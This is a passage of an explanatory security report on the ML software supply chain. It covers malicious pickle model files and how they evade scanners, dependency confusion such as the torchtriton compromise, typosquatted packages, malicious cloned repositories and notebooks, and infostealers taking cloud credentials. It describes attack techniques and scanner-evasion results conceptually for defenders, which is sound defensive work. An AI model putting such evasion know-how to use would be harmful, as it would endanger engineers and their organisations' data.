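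An up-to-date copy of PyTorch with its weights-only loading default left on would still have stopped every malicious pickle in Kellas and colleagues' tests. When a stranger's file isn't in safetensors format, this is the easiest protection to recommend.

### Scanners and lists of forbidden functions

Hugging Face scans uploaded models with several tools and shows a label beside each file. Users can still download files marked unsafe. Most scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them and check the imported functions against a list of forbidden ones, such as those that start other programs.

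A scanner's list of forbidden functions can never be complete, because few Python functions exist solely to run code but thousands of others call one of them internally. An attacker can import an obscure function from a mathematics library, which the scanner doesn't recognise, and use it to run code indirectly. A scanner that uses a list of permitted functions avoids this weakness but flags every harmless function missing from the list. Hugging Face's pickle scanner uses both kinds of list and leaves users to judge any function on neither, which Liu and colleagues doubt most users can do.

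They tested how far an attacker could take this, using a program that searched common libraries with a mixture of code analysis and a language model. Their results cover three classes of evasion:

- Unexamined ways of loading. Model files are often archives or compressed files with a pickle somewhere inside. The researchers found 22 ways to reach a pickle through five libraries, among them NumPy, PyTorch and Keras. All the scanners they tested missed 19.
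- Files that crash the scanner. Of nine they built, seven got past every scanner.
- Indirect functions. They found 133 usable ones. The best scanner missed 89% of them and the others nearly all.

The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies and received $6,000 in rewards, but some of the gaps persisted. When Pradhan and colleagues later ran 57 files from the indirect class through current tools, the open-source version of Picklescan caught seven and another scanner, ModelScan, caught none. PyTorch's weights-only loading blocked all 57 because it rejects any function that is not on its permitted list, however obscure.

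Hugging Face's safety labels can also mislead. With the site's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their Keras and Skops attacks several weeks after the flaws became public. None of the site's scanners supported the Skops format. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue", JFrog's returned "not a model", and Hugging Face combined the results into the label "Safe". A harmless Keras model with a small custom function was labelled "Unsafe". In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of the 53 respondents said that a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a model. A "Safe" label is weak evidence that a model is harmless, although scanners do catch crude attacks, which probably make up most of the real ones so far.

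### PickleBall's separate rules for each library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall for models that PyTorch's fixed list rejects. It works out a separate policy for each library. An analysis program reads the library's source code, starting from the type of model the user expects to load, and follows every type of object that such a model can contain. The resulting policy lists the functions and classes that a file may import and the smaller set that it may call. PickleBall's version of the pickle loader enforces the policy.

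PickleBall's analysis makes mistakes because Python lets programs add new kinds of data to an object at any time. PickleBall therefore replaces an unknown import with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Many models load this way because the unknown item was only a record of their training.

The researchers tested it on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. They had built two of the malicious models themselves to get past scanners.

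| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or refused (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden system calls | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | One fixed list of permitted functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions worked out for each library | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall blocked every malicious file and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3% for weights-only loading. Weights-only loading worked for every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four, but failed on two others that weights-only loading accepted. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models but only 15 of 51 YOLOv11 models. Most of the YOLO failures came from inconsistent names in the files, which seems fixable. PickleBall's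 median slowdown was only 1.75%.

The 100% figure doesn't cover undetected attacks, because the other 82 malicious files were ones that two earlier scanning projects had already found on Hugging Face. PickleBall also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted functions into something harmful. Nobody has reported such an attack, but the researchers leave the possibility open. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis program could read it. Users must also say in advance which library a model belongs to, which is why Pradhan and colleagues left PickleBall out of their own tests.

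### Watching what a model does

Another approach is to monitor what a file does rather than inspect its contents. Loading a model should involve reading some files and using memory, not starting a command shell or contacting an unknown server. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) define which actions are normal while a program loads, runs or trains a model, and present a monitor that flags anything else. They tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks, and report no missed attacks and no false alarms. The monitor also covers attacks that start only when someone uses the model, which checks at loading time cannot detect.

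The designers ran these tests themselves, and their method requires running the suspicious file on an isolated machine to find out what it does. Some malware hides its behavior when it detects such a machine. Isolation is still useful. If Hanna needs an old checkpoint that only unrestricted pickle will open, she can use a disposable virtual machine, as Microsoft advises for interview tests, and also disconnect it from the network before loading the file and saving the weights as safetensors there.

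### ShadowPickle

In July 2026 Pradhan and colleagues published three attacks that use software outside the model file. In one, the pickle calls a little-known package from PyPI that can run code. In another, it calls a Python file that the attacker supplies along with the model. The most effective attack uses a tampered package to replace a trusted part of Python with an altered version. The pickle then refers only to a function that every scanner classifies as safe, and the altered version runs the attacker's code.

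They added each attack to 1,000 ordinary text-generation models, then ran five tools on these and on 3,000 untouched models. One of the tools, Fickling, is a pickle analyser from the security company Trail of Bits.

| Tool | Tampered-package attacks caught (of 1,000) | Other two attacks caught (of 2,000) | Harmless models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
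| Fickling | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loading | 39 | 2,000 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 821 | 1,860 | 0 |

The tampered-package attack evaded the five tools 63% of the time on average, but results varied widely between them. Two caught nothing, and Fickling caught everything only because it flagged almost every model it scanned. An example uploaded to Hugging Face also got past all five scanners there, although the site's pickle scanner marked the other two attacks as suspicious. ModelTracer, which did worst on the malicious files in the PickleBall tests, did best here because it monitors what the file does.

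Pradhan and colleagues call this the first attack to get past weights-only loading. PyTorch would perhaps have rejected the same 39 models even without the attack, since it also rejected 54 of the harmless ones. But the attack works only if the victim first installs the attacker's package, and the other two work only if the victim turns weights-only loading off. The researchers argue that people will do both because model pages routinely include such instructions, and some genuine model providers do tell users to disable weights-only loading. Requests to install packages may be less common than the researchers suggest. They found only 31 requirements files in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, though a model page can also list packages to install.

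The attack shows that a permitted function is only as trustworthy as the Python installation that supplies it. It reveals less about PyTorch's restriction, which worked as designed on an installation the attacker had already altered. Installing a stranger's package usually gives the stranger a chance to run code before the engineer loads any model.

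## Misleading package names and code that runs at install, 2021 to 2024

Anyone can publish a new package on PyPI, and pip finds packages by name, so an attacker can upload one under a well-chosen name and wait for someone to install it. Attackers had long used lookalike names by 2021, when a researcher showed that the attack could also work on people who typed the right name.

### How pip and conda choose a package

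PyPA's *pip install*, the manual page from the group that maintains pip, divides an installation into four stages:

1. Pip reads the request. If Hanna gives only a name, any version will do. If she writes `==` and a number, only that version will.
2. It works out which packages to install, dependencies included. It looks on PyPI and on any other package index (a server that offers packages) that Hanna has added, and picks the latest version that fits. It normally ignores pre-releases.
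3. It builds any package that comes as source code. The result is a wheel, an archive that is ready to install. Many packages come as wheels already.
4. It unpacks the wheels into her environment.

The order in which Hanna lists her indexes does not matter, because pip installs the highest suitable version. If two indexes offer the same version, pip treats the files as interchangeable.

A source package's build code runs in the third stage. It sometimes runs in the second stage too, because pip may need it to find out what the package depends on. A wheel's code doesn't run when pip unpacks it. It usually runs later, when a script imports the package or Hanna types a command the package added, but a wheel can also include a start-up file that Python processes whenever it launches in that environment. Engineers can tell pip to refuse source packages, which prevents code from running during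 installation but doesn't protect against malicious code in a wheel. With this setting, installation fails if a package has no wheel.

Conda gets prebuilt packages from channels, its equivalent of indexes. By default, according to conda's *Managing channels*, it prefers a package from a higher-ranked channel to any version from a lower-ranked one. A stricter setting ignores the lower-ranked channel's copy. Before version 4.1.0, conda compared only version and build numbers, so the owner of one channel could replace another channel's package by uploading a copy with a very high build number. Conda's developers described this as "a risk of deliberate attacks".

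The ranking helps only if the user puts the right channel first, and ML engineers often need several. *Channel logic*, from prefix.dev, a company that makes conda-compatible tools, describes combining PyTorch's and NVIDIA's channels with the community channel conda-forge as a common case. A ready-built conda package can also contain scripts that run just before or after conda installs it, as conda's *Adding pre-link, post-link, and pre-unlink scripts* explains. prefix.dev's *Special files* calls post-link scripts "heavily discouraged", but the company still supports them for compatibility.

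### Birsan's experiment

Suppose a company keeps a private package called labtools, now at version 1.4, on its own index. Its engineers install it with the pip option `--extra-index-url`, which makes pip search the company's index as well as PyPI. If a stranger publishes labtools 99.0 on PyPI, pip will install that version because its number is higher. This attack, called dependency confusion, requires neither a typing mistake by an engineer nor access to the company's index.

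The stranger does need to know the private package's name, but Alex Birsan, a security researcher, found that companies routinely leaked such names. Duo's *Keeping dependencies straight in the software supply chain* recounts that he and a colleague, Justin Gardner, were reading a file that listed the packages an internal PayPal application needed. Some of the names did not exist on npm, the JavaScript registry, so they were probably private. Birsan uploaded his own packages to npm under those names. In the second half of 2020 he collected hundreds more names, mostly from JavaScript files on companies' public websites, and extended the test to Python and Ruby.

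Birsan's packages reported the username, machine name and folder of each installation, which was enough to identify the company. They reached more than 35 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp, Tesla and Uber. All had permitted security testing, through public reward programmes or private agreements, according to SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks*. He earned about $130,000.

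Three-quarters of the reports came from npm packages, but Birsan had found more JavaScript names, so this doesn't show that Python is safer. The only success rate in these accounts is for Ruby, where he knew private package names from eight organisations and got into four of them.

Within days of his announcement, other people had published more than 275 copycat packages on npm, according to TechBeacon's *Lesson from supply chain attacks*. Microsoft blamed a design flaw in package managers and said that only reconfiguring them would help. Pip's behaviour already had an official vulnerability number, CVE-2018-20225. Safety's *PyPI*, an entry in a security company's catalogue, notes that others consider the behaviour intended and hold users responsible for using the option safely. Pip's developers added a warning in version 21.1 but kept the rule of installing the highest version.

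### The torchtriton compromise

PyTorch publishes automatic daily builds, called nightly versions, for people who want the newest features. In 2022 the Linux builds needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. The security blogger adamcysec explains in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* that the file was too large for PyPI. The command for installing a nightly version therefore used `--extra-index-url` and `--pre`, which allows pre-releases. PyTorch had not registered the name torchtriton on PyPI, so somebody else could register it.

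Anyone who used pip to install PyTorch's Linux nightly version between 25 and 30 December 2022 got the attacker's torchtriton package. PyTorch said in its notice of 31 December that PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes, but pip gives no index priority, according to its manual. According to adamcysec, pip chose the attacker's package because it had a higher version number than PyTorch's. Safety's *PyPi* (2023) lists the malicious package as version 3.0.0. The cause affects the fix, because if PyPI did take precedence, an empty package registered there to protect a name would be installed instead of the real one.

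The attacker had added a program to torchtriton that collected:

- the machine's name, the username, the current folder, the addresses of its name servers and all environment variables;
- two system files, one listing known machines and the other user accounts;
- Git settings and the contents of the SSH folder;
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder.

The program skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more. Keys, access tokens and most source files are smaller than that, and checkpoints are far larger. It sent everything it collected out in encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses. Birsan had also used DNS because companies are less likely to block it.

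The program ran when a script imported the triton code, not during installation. PyTorch did not import triton by default. People who installed the nightly version but never imported triton should have been safe, as were users of PyTorch's stable releases.

PyTorch learned of the package at about 4:40 p.m. GMT on 30 December. It withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton, renamed the dependency pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Adamcysec gives the dummy's version as 0.0.1, low enough that PyTorch's own file would be installed instead. PyTorch also asked PyPI to delete the malicious package and hand over the old name.

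PyTorch's notice gives no download count. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* puts it at more than 3,000 before the package was removed, while iTnews' *Python's PyPI registry suffers another supply-chain attack* cites the security company Snyk's estimate of just over 2,700 a week. The number of people who lost keys is unknown. Download counts don't measure it, because some downloads come from mirrors, which are servers that copy everything on PyPI, and not everyone who installed the package imported triton.

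The uploader told reporters that the package "was not intended to be malicious" and that he was looking for vulnerable companies. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports that some experts doubted him because the program took SSH keys, disguised its code, and used known techniques for avoiding analysis in virtual machines. Birsan, by comparison, had identified his targets with three pieces of information and their internet addresses. The victims had to replace their keys regardless of the uploader's motive.

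### Lookalike names

In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that people may type by mistake or confuse with a real one. In September 2020, npm removed a malicious package called electorn, an imitation of the popular electron. An attacker can use the same trick with internet addresses. While investigating a malicious package called yocolor in March 2024, a PyPI administrator found the domain pythanhosted.org, one letter away from the address where PyPI keeps its files, but could not tell how anyone had used it. PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) counts 116 downloads of yocolor, many of them by mirrors.

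A later case was aimed at people working with AI. On 29 January 2025, when public interest in the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was intense, someone uploaded packages called deepseeek and deepseekai to PyPI. The first name is a misspelling, and the second is one an engineer might reasonably guess. According to Positive Technologies' *Malicious packages deepseeek and deepseekai published in Python Package Index*, each package added a command of the same name that stole the user's environment variables when run. The Russian security company reported both packages to PyPI, which blocked them 29 minutes after the first upload and eight minutes after the second.

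The packages had 222 downloads by then. In the breakdown by country, only 18 of those came from pip and another 18 from a mirroring program. Most of the rest came through browsers and other tools, and some were probably automatic scans. Few people can have run the command, though the company thought a slower response could have meant many more victims.

### Habits that raise the odds

Dependency confusion through pip needs an engineer who combines a public index with another one, and an attacker who knows a name that exists only on the other. Builds for particular GPUs are often too big for PyPI, so engineers add a second index without thinking of it as private. Anyone can read the names on it, including torchtriton's, so an attacker doesn't need to search for leaked names as Birsan did. A participant in *Pip vulnerability*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, used the two conditions to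 reassure people who have no private index, but engineers who install GPU software this way can still be exposed.

Nightly versions add to the risk because they change every day and bring in dependencies that few people have examined. A requirements file without exact versions has a similar effect because pip then accepts the newest suitable release. The torchtriton incident is direct evidence against extra indexes and nightly builds, while the argument against unpinned files rests more on how pip works than on any count of victims.

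Engineers also tend to install whatever an error message names. When a script fails because Python can't find a module called `cv2`, the obvious response is to install a package called cv2, but the usual package is called opencv-python. Python doesn't require the two names to match, so an attacker can register the one in the error message. (Language models that suggest nonexistent packages create a similar opening.)

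### Which defences would have worked

Pinning means requesting an exact version of a package. Pinning PyTorch alone would not necessarily have fixed the version of torchtriton, which pip installed as a dependency. Pinning every dependency is better, but pip accepts the same version from any index, so an attacker could still publish a file with the expected version number.

Hashes remove that ambiguity. A hash is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and pip can refuse any file whose hash differs from the one in the requirements file. If any package in the list has a hash, pip by default requires exact versions and hashes for all of them, including dependencies, according to PyPA's *Secure installs*. Pip 26.2 added a way to relax this, mainly for projects that also install code from Git or a local folder. According to Debian's copy of the pip documentation, hashes protect even against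 a compromise of PyPI itself.

But a hash can't show that a file was harmless when someone recorded the hash. An engineer who made a new list of hashes for a nightly build on 27 December could have included the malicious file's. Nightly users run this risk more often than others because every new build needs new hashes.

A company can also run a single internal index with its own packages and approved public ones, and have engineers use it instead of PyPI. In pip that means using `--index-url`, which replaces PyPI, rather than `--extra-index-url`, which only adds to it. Most package managers, though perhaps not all, allowed a similar change, according to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*. The internal index must also block any public package that has the same name as a private one. Microsoft (2021) changed its product Azure Artifacts to do this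 by default. Even a well-configured index fails if an engineer adds another one, because pip will "happily 'unmask'" the blocked name, as a participant in *Dependency notation including the index URL* put it. An engineer can add one just by copying a GPU installation command from a web page. Pipenv, another installer, can tie a package such as torch to one named index.

The third defence is to reserve names. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommends that companies on npm use a scope, a prefix under which only its owner may publish. On PyPI, a company can register a dummy package with a low version number, as PyTorch did afterwards.

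| Defence | torchtriton, 2022 | deepseeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the main package only | Not reliably, because the malicious package was a dependency | No |
| Exact versions and hashes for every package | Yes, if someone recorded them before 25 December | No, if the wrong name was already in the list |
| Single internal index | Yes, if it held PyTorch's file, blocked the public one and was the only index in use | Yes, if it offered only approved packages |
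| Reserved name | Yes | Only if someone had thought of that misspelling |
| Refusing source packages | Not reliably, because the program ran on import | Not reliably, because the theft began with a command |

Reserving torchtriton on PyPI would have been the easiest of these measures and the only one that protected every nightly user without any effort from them, but only PyTorch could sensibly have done it. Engineers who didn't want to rely on PyTorch's foresight needed a complete list of hashes or a strict internal index, and both take away some of the convenience that makes people use nightly builds.

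## Cloned research code, notebooks and dataset loaders, 2021 to 2026

Security researchers often have to run strangers' code, even though they know better than most people that it can be malicious. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean operators were exploiting this. ML engineers who try out code from research papers run a similar risk, usually with less practice at spotting malicious code.

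### The 2021 campaign against security researchers

The operators began by building a reputation. Microsoft traced their Twitter activity back to mid-2020 and estimated that they had roughly 2,000 followers, including many prominent researchers. They also ran a blog about software flaws. Weidemann (2021) noted in Google's report on the campaign, *New campaign targeting security researchers*, that the blog carried guest posts by real researchers who did not know who was behind it. When viewers pointed out that the operators had faked a video of a successful attack, they used a second Twitter account to insist it was real.

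After some friendly conversation, they would offer to work with a researcher on a vulnerability and send over a project for Visual Studio, Microsoft's tool for building software. (Visual Studio Code, the editor in which Hanna opens repositories, is a different product.) Along with the promised source code, the project contained a build event, a command that Visual Studio runs while it turns source code into a program. This one launched malware from a file whose name suggested a harmless database. The malware ran when the researcher built the project, even if they never started the finished program.

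The malware contacted the operators' servers every minute. Microsoft saw the operators list all the files on a victim's disk, take screenshots and install more tools. One of their tools stole passwords saved in Chrome. According to CISA (2021), the US government's cybersecurity agency, the operators wanted information including exploits and vulnerabilities not yet known to the software's makers.

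One target was Alejandro Caceres, who owns a security research company. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that a friend had vetted the person who approached him, and that Caceres opened the project. Despite his expertise, he did not recognise the trap, but he habitually isolated such code in a virtual machine, so it caused no real harm.

Other researchers were infected simply by following a link to the blog, on computers running up-to-date versions of Windows and Chrome. Google could not explain how, and Microsoft suspected a flaw in Chrome but couldn't prove it. Neither company said how many people the operators had infected. The campaign continued after it became public. The 31 March update to *Campaign targeting cybersecurity researchers detected*, an alert from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a new website for an invented security company called SecuriElite.

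### How a cloned repository runs code

Few ML papers come with a Visual Studio project, but their repositories offer similar openings.

The instructions usually start with setup. Hanna types a command that installs the repository as a package, or runs a script that fetches data and creates folders. She sees progress messages but no confirmation prompt, because typing the command counted as consent. Neither pip nor the command line will protect her, but she can read the script first or run it somewhere isolated.

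Many papers also include custom GPU code that she must compile for her machine. Build instructions can run any command, as the build event did in 2021. Some projects compile the code only when a script first needs it, so compiler messages may appear mid-experiment. A prebuilt version from a publisher she trusts would let her skip this step, but few papers offer one.

Visual Studio Code's tasks, which the fake recruiters used in their coding tests, can start as soon as a folder opens. If Hanna declines when the editor asks whether she trusts the authors, she can still read and edit the files, but the tasks don't run. This safeguard is useful but easy to switch off by accident, because the same dialog offers to trust everything in the parent folder. An engineer who keeps all her clones in one place and ticks that box once will get no warning about the next clone. Turning off the separate setting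 that lets tasks start by themselves is a sensible second barrier.

Configuration files look even less like programs. Researchers run the same experiment many times with small changes, so they keep choices such as the network's size in a text file. Tools such as Hydra, which is popular in ML research, also let the file specify a Python class or function and the arguments to pass to it. The program then imports and calls it, though Hanna sees only a list of settings. This makes it easy to swap one network for another, but researchers exploited the same weakness in Keras's JSON files. The program's developers can guard against misuse by accepting only names from an approved list.

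If an engineer is already running all of a stranger's code, a malicious configuration file adds little danger, since the stranger could have put the same instructions in a script. The file matters more when the engineer copies it alone, for example to try someone's settings with a trusted library, and may believe it contains only numbers.

### Models and datasets that come with code

Safetensors does not protect against the Python code that publishers often include with the weights of unusually designed models. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. Otherwise, loading stops with a message to read the code and then set the option, but an engineer in a hurry may set it without reading the code.

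Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how common custom code is on five model hubs. They found it in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two Chinese hubs. PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, a collection of image-recognition models, had only 42 repositories between them, and all 42 relied on custom code. These figures count repositories, not downloads, so they don't show how often engineers run such code. A well-known model can account for a lot of use, and the researchers give DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

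A signature search of Hugging Face repositories with custom code found no clear evidence of malware. About 7% of the repositories matched at least one malware signature, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. Several scanners used by Hugging Face also found nothing in the code that runs at loading, but this is weak reassurance because they mainly examine model files, not the Python code beside them. The signature search could also miss an attack that nobody had catalogued. Still, malicious code of this kind does not appear to have been common.

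As of October 2025, none of the five hubs fully isolated a model's code when a user loaded it. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions to its 16 repositories before accepting them, but this would be impractical for two million. PyTorch Hub asks users to confirm that they trust a repository. Hugging Face scans uploads and displays warnings, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that the sample code users copy from its model pages does not explain the risk of allowing a model's code to run.

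They also read about 600 online discussions of these options. Many users thought that `trust_remote_code` only let the library read descriptive information about a model. Others confused it with pinning the repository to one version. Pinning means Hanna keeps getting the version she has read, even if someone later takes over the publisher's account, but it doesn't stop the code in that version from running. Some users refused to turn on the option and edited the model's files by hand, and the organisers of some benchmarks forbade it. Others asked the library's developers to add built-in support for particular models. That is the best solution for a popular model, since users then need only trust the library they already use.

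Loading a dataset could also run someone else's code. A dataset on Hugging Face could include a loading script, a Python program that downloaded the files and arranged them into examples. For years the company's Datasets library ran these scripts without requiring permission, and the user saw little more than a progress bar. The library began to require permission in 2024, and version 4.0, released in July 2025, dropped support for the scripts, so publishers now have to offer the data in ordinary file formats. Dropping the scripts is a more thorough fix than requiring permission because it leaves the user no decision to get wrong. But a requirements file from an older paper may specify an earlier version of the library that still supports them.

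### How often repositories are malicious

In *Beyond the Surface* (2022), the Leiden University team of El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya studied GitHub repositories that claim to demonstrate known vulnerabilities. Security testers download these much as ML engineers download a paper's code. According to the security company Bitdefender, the first version of the study found 4,893 malicious repositories out of 47,313, or 10.3%. The revised version of June 2023 replaces that figure with 899 out of 47,285, or 1.9%.

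One of the 899 repositories, for a serious Windows flaw known as BlueKeep, hid a small script in a line of encoded text. Someone skimming the code would have seen only a long string of letters and numbers. The script fetched another from a public website, and the second script started Houdini, malware in use since at least 2013.

Even the lower count includes some repositories that were not real attacks. Curtis Brazzell, a security researcher, had planted 41 of them to find out how many people would run such code without reading it. The total also includes copies of the same repository. In 782 cases the evidence was a Windows program that VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus scanners, had marked as malicious. The researchers tried to exclude ordinary hacking tools, which scanners also flag.

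Their later study dealt with both problems. El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *SecurePoC*, removed duplicates and estimated that 508 of 20,423 different repositories were malicious, or 2.5%. They arrived at this number in three steps:

1. Their tool picked out 4,839 repositories that contained ready-built programs or web addresses.
2. An experienced analyst checked 312 of these and confirmed malicious content in 33, or about 10.5%.
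3. Applying 10.5% to all 4,839 gives 508.

The analyst confirmed only 16 of the 172 programs that VirusTotal had flagged in the sample, which showed that the scanners were unreliable for this kind of code. The count of 899 may therefore be too high, even after the earlier attempt to exclude hacking tools.

The researchers call the newer estimate a lower bound, partly because the analyst did not examine anything VirusTotal had passed. The analyst found nothing malicious in 100 repositories that the tool had not flagged, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of 2% or 3%, which would mean several hundred more malicious repositories among the nearly 14,000 unflagged ones.

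Popularity did not help distinguish malicious repositories from the others in the first study. At least three-quarters of each group had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Thirteen months after the team collected its data, 851 of the 899 malicious repositories were still on GitHub.

None of these studies measured repositories attached to research papers, so they give no basis for assuming a rate of about 2% there. Exploit code hides malware unusually well because its users expect it to look dangerous and set off antivirus warnings. A paper normally links to a repository owned by its named authors, who have reputations to protect. An attacker would more likely publish an "improved" copy under another name or take over an author's account, two of the scenarios that Siddiq and colleagues consider for models. Hanna can avoid the copy by following the link in the paper instead of searching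 GitHub for the title, but she has little defence against a stolen account because it looks the same as before.

### Notebooks

A notebook poses an additional risk because it stores the results of its last run beside the code. These results can include parts of a web page, such as an interactive chart, which may contain JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run. A script on the notebook's page could use Hanna's login to run Python code on the notebook's server, so opening the file might be enough to start an attack.

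Jupyter blocks scripts in a notebook's stored results unless the user has run the cells themselves or marked the notebook as trusted. When a user runs and saves a notebook, Jupyter signs it with a secret key kept on their machine. A stranger's notebook has no valid signature, so its scripts are blocked and some charts don't appear. Reading each cell before running it is safer than marking the whole notebook as trusted to get the charts back.

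Reading a notebook before running it takes discipline, because most notebook software has a command that runs every cell from top to bottom. Cells can install packages or run shell commands as well as do calculations, and a long notebook may have one line that does so among hundreds of harmless ones.

A notebook server can be attacked even if every notebook on it is harmless. Hanna often runs the server on a remote GPU machine and opens it in her laptop's browser. The quickest way to set this up is to let the server accept connections from any address. Some people also turn off the access token to avoid copying it. Without the token, anyone who finds the server can run code as its owner. It is safer to have the server accept connections only from its own machine and to reach it through an SSH tunnel, which encrypts the browser's traffic. The token is still worth keeping, since other users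 of a shared machine can connect to the server locally.

In April 2026, a flaw in marimo, a newer alternative to Jupyter, showed the risk of relying on a login check alone. Marimo includes a terminal for typing commands to the operating system. GCVE's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, explains that the marimo server checked for a login on other connections but not on the terminal's. Anyone who could reach the server could open a terminal on it without a password or token. The flaw, CVE-2026-39987, affected versions up to 0.20.4.

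Marimo's maintainers published the advisory on 8 April. The cloud security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 9 hours and 41 minutes later, according to eSecurity Planet's *Marimo RCE Flaw Exploited Within Hours of Disclosure*. Sysdig also saw an intruder steal credentials in less than three minutes. SecurityWeek's *Critical Marimo Flaw Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* adds that the attacker worked out the method from the advisory. On 23 April CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987*.

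The number of servers at risk was probably small. *Root in One Request* (Raj, Kennedy and Staicu, 2026), an analysis from the security company Endor Labs, estimated that tens to hundreds might still be exposed and advised users to upgrade to version 0.23.0. Marimo had almost 20,000 stars on GitHub at the time, so most people interested in it evidently did not have a server open to the internet. Prompt updating was hardly a realistic defence for those who did, because few teams install a new version within ten hours. Engineers who reached their servers only through SSH were at much less risk, because outsiders could not connect to the faulty terminal.

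### Running the authors' code in isolation

ML researchers expect one another to publish code, and running it is the quickest way to check a paper's claims. Hanna could write her own version from the paper's description, but that might take weeks, and if her results differed she wouldn't know whether the paper was wrong or she had made a mistake. Avoiding strangers' code would therefore make research in her field harder to check, and most engineers would ignore advice to do so.

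Reading code before running it is more realistic for small projects. Half of the exploit repositories in the Leiden team's 2025 study had at most 414 human-readable lines, though a quarter had over 2,000. But research code also brings in packages with many more lines, and the 2021 malware was in a prebuilt file that nobody could have checked by reading.

Isolation avoids the conflict because the experiment gives the same result wherever it runs. After the 2021 campaign, Google suggested separate physical or virtual machines for research, for web browsing and for files from other people, and Microsoft advised building untrusted projects in a virtual machine. But a virtual machine on a laptop usually can't use a powerful GPU, which is a problem for ML engineers. They have three common alternatives: a throwaway container, a notebook that runs on a cloud provider's computers, or a separate machine,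 bought or rented, that holds no company credentials. A container is a packaged environment that has its own files but shares the core of the host's operating system, called the kernel.

| Where the code runs | What it can't normally reach | What it can still reach | How people undo the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway container on the laptop | SSH keys, browser sessions and other files in the home folder | The internet, and the host's kernel, which may have flaws | Sharing the whole home folder with the container, or passing in tokens |
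| Cloud notebook | Files and programs on the laptop | The internet, files stored with the notebook, and anything its cloud account can open | Connecting a personal file store, or pasting a model-hub token into a cell |
| Separate machine without credentials | The laptop's files, and company accounts | The internet, and perhaps other machines on the same network | Logging in to company services from it, or forwarding the laptop's SSH agent |

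A container is the easiest to create and delete, and it suits most code that Hanna has no particular reason to suspect. It also makes results easier to reproduce because it can record the exact version of every package. A separate machine on a separate network is the strongest choice, because an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw gains only a computer with nothing on it. A cloud notebook can be almost as good if its account has no access to company data. An account for a company-provided notebook may have that access, because administrators often connect it to storage so that people can work.

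All three allow internet access by default, so they protect only the data Hanna keeps out of them. If she tests a paper's method on her employer's private data, the stranger's code can read that data and send it elsewhere, and deleting the container afterwards won't bring back a stolen copy. To prevent this, she can install the packages and download any public files first, then disconnect the environment from the network before adding the private data. Some research code fails without a connection, often because it reports progress to an online service, but it can usually run with that feature turned off.

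## Infostealers and long-lived cloud credentials, 2022 to 2026

Infostealers are malware that collects passwords, browser sessions, keys and tokens and sends them to an operator, who can use them from another computer or sell them. The damage a thief can do with a stolen key depends largely on how long the key keeps working. Some keys work for years, though an infostealer may need only a minute on a laptop to take them.

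### What an infostealer takes from a laptop

Infostealers can arrive in a fake coding test, a package or an ordinary-looking app. They mostly copy files from the standard locations where common tools keep them. Elastic's *Bit ByBit* describes a script that other researchers had seen North Korean operators run. The script took browser data, the keychain file where macOS stores passwords, and the folders that hold settings and keys for SSH, Kubernetes, AWS and Google Cloud. macOS encrypts the keychain, so some infostealers also show a fake prompt asking for the user's password.

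Hanna's laptop would also hold a key for an experiment tracker, a service such as Weights & Biases where researchers record the settings and results of training runs.

| Item | What it opens | How long it usually works |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud access key | Whatever her cloud account allows, such as reading training data, starting GPU machines or creating more keys | Until someone revokes it |
| SSH private key | Every server that holds the matching public key | Until someone removes the public key from each server |
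| Model-hub token | Private models and datasets; with write permission, the thief can also replace them | Until someone revokes it, unless she set an expiry date |
| Experiment-tracker key | Settings, results and notes from training runs, sometimes with data and checkpoints | Usually until someone revokes it |
| Kubernetes configuration | The cluster, where the thief can submit jobs and perhaps read other jobs' secrets | From minutes to a year or more, depending on the type of credential |
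| Browser cookies | Sites where she is logged in, such as email, source code and the cloud provider's control page | Hours to weeks |

The experiment-tracker key is easy to overlook. It may not give access to the weights, but it gives access to a record of which ideas worked and which failed, and that record is a good part of a company's algorithmic insights.

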